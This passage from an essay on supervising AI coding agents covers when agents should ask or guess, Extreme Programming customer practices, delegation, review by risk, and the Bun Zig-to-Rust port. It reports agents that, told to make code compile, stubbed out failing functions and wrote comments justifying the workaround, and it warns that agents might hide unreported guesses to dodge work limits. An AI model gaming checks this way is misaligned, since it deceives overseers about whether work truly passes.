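An agent that must ask questions could ask them all before it starts or raise each one as it comes up. Li and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same 100 jobs. When the models could also ask during coding, GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26% and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. The researchers suspect the models confused their old assumptions with the client's later answers.

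This seems to be only limited evidence against iterative supervision, because the client in the experiment had a complete set of requirements from the beginning and didn't need a draft to discover what she wanted. The agents could also examine the supplied files before they asked anything, and that kind of access matters. Trinh and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 11% of the gaps when it saw only the description of a database task, and 61% when it could explore the database and run queries.

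A reasonable compromise is for the agent to look through the shop's files and records first, then ask the owner its questions in one batch. She would then have more time for questions that only come up once there is a draft.

All of these results depend on who answers the questions. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) explicitly assumes that the answers are correct. Li and colleagues had a second model check the simulated client's replies, and it sent back 561 of 4,418. Roughly 300 of those were wrong as first written, so the client was wrong at least about 7% of the time even though it had the full requirements.

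In the experiments by Trinh, Li, Tang and their colleagues, the agent had only one person, real or simulated, to ask. The experiments therefore don't show whether an agent can choose sensibly between asking an assistant who may be wrong and asking an owner who is busy.

### Getting more from the customer

Extreme Programming teams faced the same shortage of customer time, and some found ways to ease it. Martin and Biddle's *XP Customer Practices* describes eight practices that emerged from the 11 projects Martin studied. Nobody measured how many more decisions customers made using these practices or how many mistakes the practices prevented.

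In Customer Pairing, two people share the customer's job. At one company, two users worked together almost all the time and seldom decided anything alone. This may have improved their decisions, and one of them said the job would have been very difficult without a second opinion. But it could not double the number of decisions, because both people worked on each one. At another company, two analysts each covered about half of the regions that would use the software, then agreed on what to tell the programmers. Dividing the work this way adds more capacity if most questions concern only one region.

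Martin and colleagues report that pairing helped the customers in every case they found, though programmers sometimes got conflicting directions. Some programmers exploited this by going to whichever customer would give them the answer they wanted. Agents could cause the same problem by accident. If one agent asks the shop owner about refunds and another asks her business partner, the shop may end up with two policies unless both agents check a shared record of decisions.

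In Programmer On-site, programmers visit users to see how they work. This is meant to help the programmers understand the users and make useful suggestions, and it should also improve their guesses. For an agent, the closest equivalent might be access to the shop's complaints and past refunds. If these reduced its error rate from 40% to 20%, the agent would be as reliable as the assistant and wouldn't need to ask her anything. It should then guess, and wait for the owner only if a mistake would waste more than 467 minutes. Martin and colleagues warn that programmers who have learned a little about the users may decide they know best. An agent that has read 1,000 old refunds could make the same mistake about the first special offer.

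A programmer can also spend an iteration or two as the Customer's Apprentice, helping the customer with her own work. At one company, programmers complained that their customer wrote too few requests and left out details. One of them went to help and discovered how much time the customer spent finding people and getting them to explain what they wanted. The complaints stopped, and the team worked together better. An agent could take over some of this work, such as collecting comments and drafting requests, reducing the time the owner needs for each decision. It would be less useful when two departments disagree and someone has to persuade one to give way.

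Some teams could also save time by dropping meetings that nobody needs. Martin and colleagues describe weekly demonstrations in which programmers and customers each saw no benefit for themselves but thought the other group found them useful. The team had started them because of technical problems early in the project and never reconsidered whether to continue.

All of these practices need a customer who is willing to take part. Hoda and colleagues concluded that the workarounds they found, which they call "Agile Undercover", can help other teams whose customers are not involved enough. Such workarounds can keep programmers working without the shop owner, but the programmers still need to learn her refund policy from her. The interviews show that teams used the workarounds, but they are weaker evidence that the resulting software met customers' needs.

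### Delegating decisions and running fewer agents

The owner can receive fewer questions by giving the assistant authority to decide some of them. For example, she might let it decide anything that costs less than $50 a month and can be reversed within a day. The assistant then no longer has to predict what she would decide on those questions.

If delegation halved the assistant's error rate to 10%, the rule would favour asking her whenever a mistake would waste between 33 and 1,200 minutes. That upper limit, above which the agent should wait for the owner, is three times what it would be without delegation. Some proxies in the field studies did well with delegated authority, but no comparison isolates its effect. Delegation fails when the assistant has authority over something she doesn't understand, because people are then less likely to question her answer. It can also fail when a decision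 turns out to exceed the limit of her authority. For example, a refund rule may look like a $20 decision but become a $2,000 one if an offer is popular.

Another option is to limit unfinished work, so that agents can't start new tasks while too many are waiting for a person. In the earlier queue example, going from 12 agents to six reduced decisions per hour by about a fifth but cut the average wait from 60 minutes to 14. Getting an answer from the owner would then take the agent 24 minutes instead of 70, and waiting for her would be worthwhile whenever a mistake would waste more than 93 minutes. Running fewer agents can therefore improve the work as well as shorten the queue, because more questions go to the person most likely to answer them correctly.

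The closest practice in Martin's research is the Programmer Holiday. On one project, the customers did not know what the next release should contain, so the programmers spent a whole iteration on technical improvements they chose themselves while the customers worked it out. Martin and Biddle present this as good for both sides, but they describe only one project and report no measurements of the result.

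Such a holiday would be less useful with agents, because they might finish the improvements in an afternoon and leave a pile of changes for someone to review. But the shop can stop some of its agents instead, since an agent that isn't running costs little, whereas a company pays its programmers whether or not they have work. The limit would fail if agents guessed to avoid it, because a task containing an unreported guess doesn't appear to be waiting for anybody.

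### Choosing what to check

The owner must also decide which finished work to review. Review by risk means carefully checking work where a mistake is likely or would be serious, and checking the rest lightly or not at all.

On the day when agents deliver 60 versions of the form, she has an hour to test them. As before, one version in ten contains a wrong refund, a 20-minute test finds 90% of these errors, and a one-minute glance finds 10%. If she glances at all 60, she finds 0.6 errors on average. If she picks three at random and tests them properly, she finds 0.27. Careful testing finds more errors than glancing only if at least 22% of the versions she selects are faulty, which is more than double the 10% she would get by picking at random.

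An easy way to improve the odds is to select changes for human review that affect money or customers' personal data, or that nobody could undo. Mistakes in these changes also do the most harm. This method is less reliable if an agent decides what is risky. Tang and colleagues found that models barely distinguished facts that would change a plan from similar facts that wouldn't. An agent that never noticed the question of the third mug would probably classify the form as a routine change.

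For this reason, the owner should also check a few of the supposedly safe changes, chosen at random. If she often finds serious mistakes among them, the sorting doesn't work. Such an audit can also supply the error rates that the rule for guessing and asking needs, but getting useful figures takes a fair amount of work. If she reviews 20 of the assistant's answers and would reverse four, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%, so she couldn't tell whether it was below the 35% at which asking the assistant stops being worthwhile. If she reviews 100 and would reverse 20, the range narrows to between 13% and 29%, but at ten minutes each, the reviews take her nearly 17 hours.

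An audit can expose a weak check, as the planted commands did, but the company may not fix it. Random checks are also likely to miss rare disasters. If one change in 1,000 would delete the order history, she could check 100 changes and still have about a 90% chance of missing it.

### A port with the answers already written

One engineer recently supervised far more agents than the arithmetic for the mug shop would allow. Bun is a program that runs and manages JavaScript software, and its developers wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust to prevent crashes and memory leaks. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he did this in 11 days in May, using about 50 automated workflows and as many as 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude at once. The copies translated 535,496 lines of Zig and wrote about 1,300 lines a minute at their peak. Sumner estimates that the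 job would have taken three engineers a year.

Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model, so he had reason to present the project favourably. But he also describes what went wrong, and users could test the result themselves.

Sumner spent his own time mainly on decisions that applied to many files. Before any translation began, he talked with Claude for about three hours about how to express Bun's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into written instructions. That comes to less than eight seconds for each of the 1,448 files. He tried the process on three files before starting on the rest. For most of the 11 days, he watched the workflows and changed their instructions when he saw a problem. For example, some agents told to make the code compile replaced the functions that caused errors with empty ones. Sumner had the AI reviewers reject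 long comments justifying such workarounds, and they stopped within hours.

He could work this way because hardly any questions had to wait for a customer. He had decided that the new Bun should behave like the old one, so an agent unsure what a function should do could read the original. Bun also had a test suite that made more than a million checks on each of three operating systems. The tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked on the new program as well as the old one. All of them had to pass before he merged the code, and he confirmed that the agents hadn't skipped any.

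People still had to check the agents' work. Each change went to two AI reviewers that had not written it. Sumner, who knew the program well enough to recognise a mistake, audited the reviewers to make sure they were catching differences between the old code and the new. He also read much of the code himself.

The old program and its tests did not catch every mistake. Sumner counts 19 known regressions, meaning things that worked before the port and then stopped working. In one case, an agent used 64 as a placeholder for a number that should have been 2,048. It wrote a comment saying that someone would replace the placeholder in a later phase, but nobody did. Despite the comment, the error got past two reviewers and a million checks. Bun could then track only about 270,000 file names instead of 8.4 million, and some users' projects exceeded the limit.

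The agents also copied at least one mistake from the old code. An existing program shows what the software does, which may differ from what its users need. If the mug shop's old form had always refunded $12 on the third mug, a faithful port would do the same and pass every test, even if the owner had never approved the refund.

Gergely concludes in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that a project like this needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well and extremely robust tests. He quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who thinks the model is best at difficult, focused tasks with "clear reward functions". The article relies largely on Sumner's account, so it is more an informed opinion about the port than independent evidence.

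A new product has no old program to check against, and its tests can cover only decisions that somebody has already made. The shop owner could imitate part of Sumner's method by spending three hours with an agent before it starts, working through returns and writing down the refund she wants in each case. The agent could turn those examples into tests and run them on every later version, so she wouldn't have to answer the same questions again. But she would have to decide how the product should behave, whereas Sumner's three hours covered how to translate behaviour that Bun's developers had settled over five years. If she didn't think of a buyer who returns one mug out of three, the agent would have nowhere to look up the refund.
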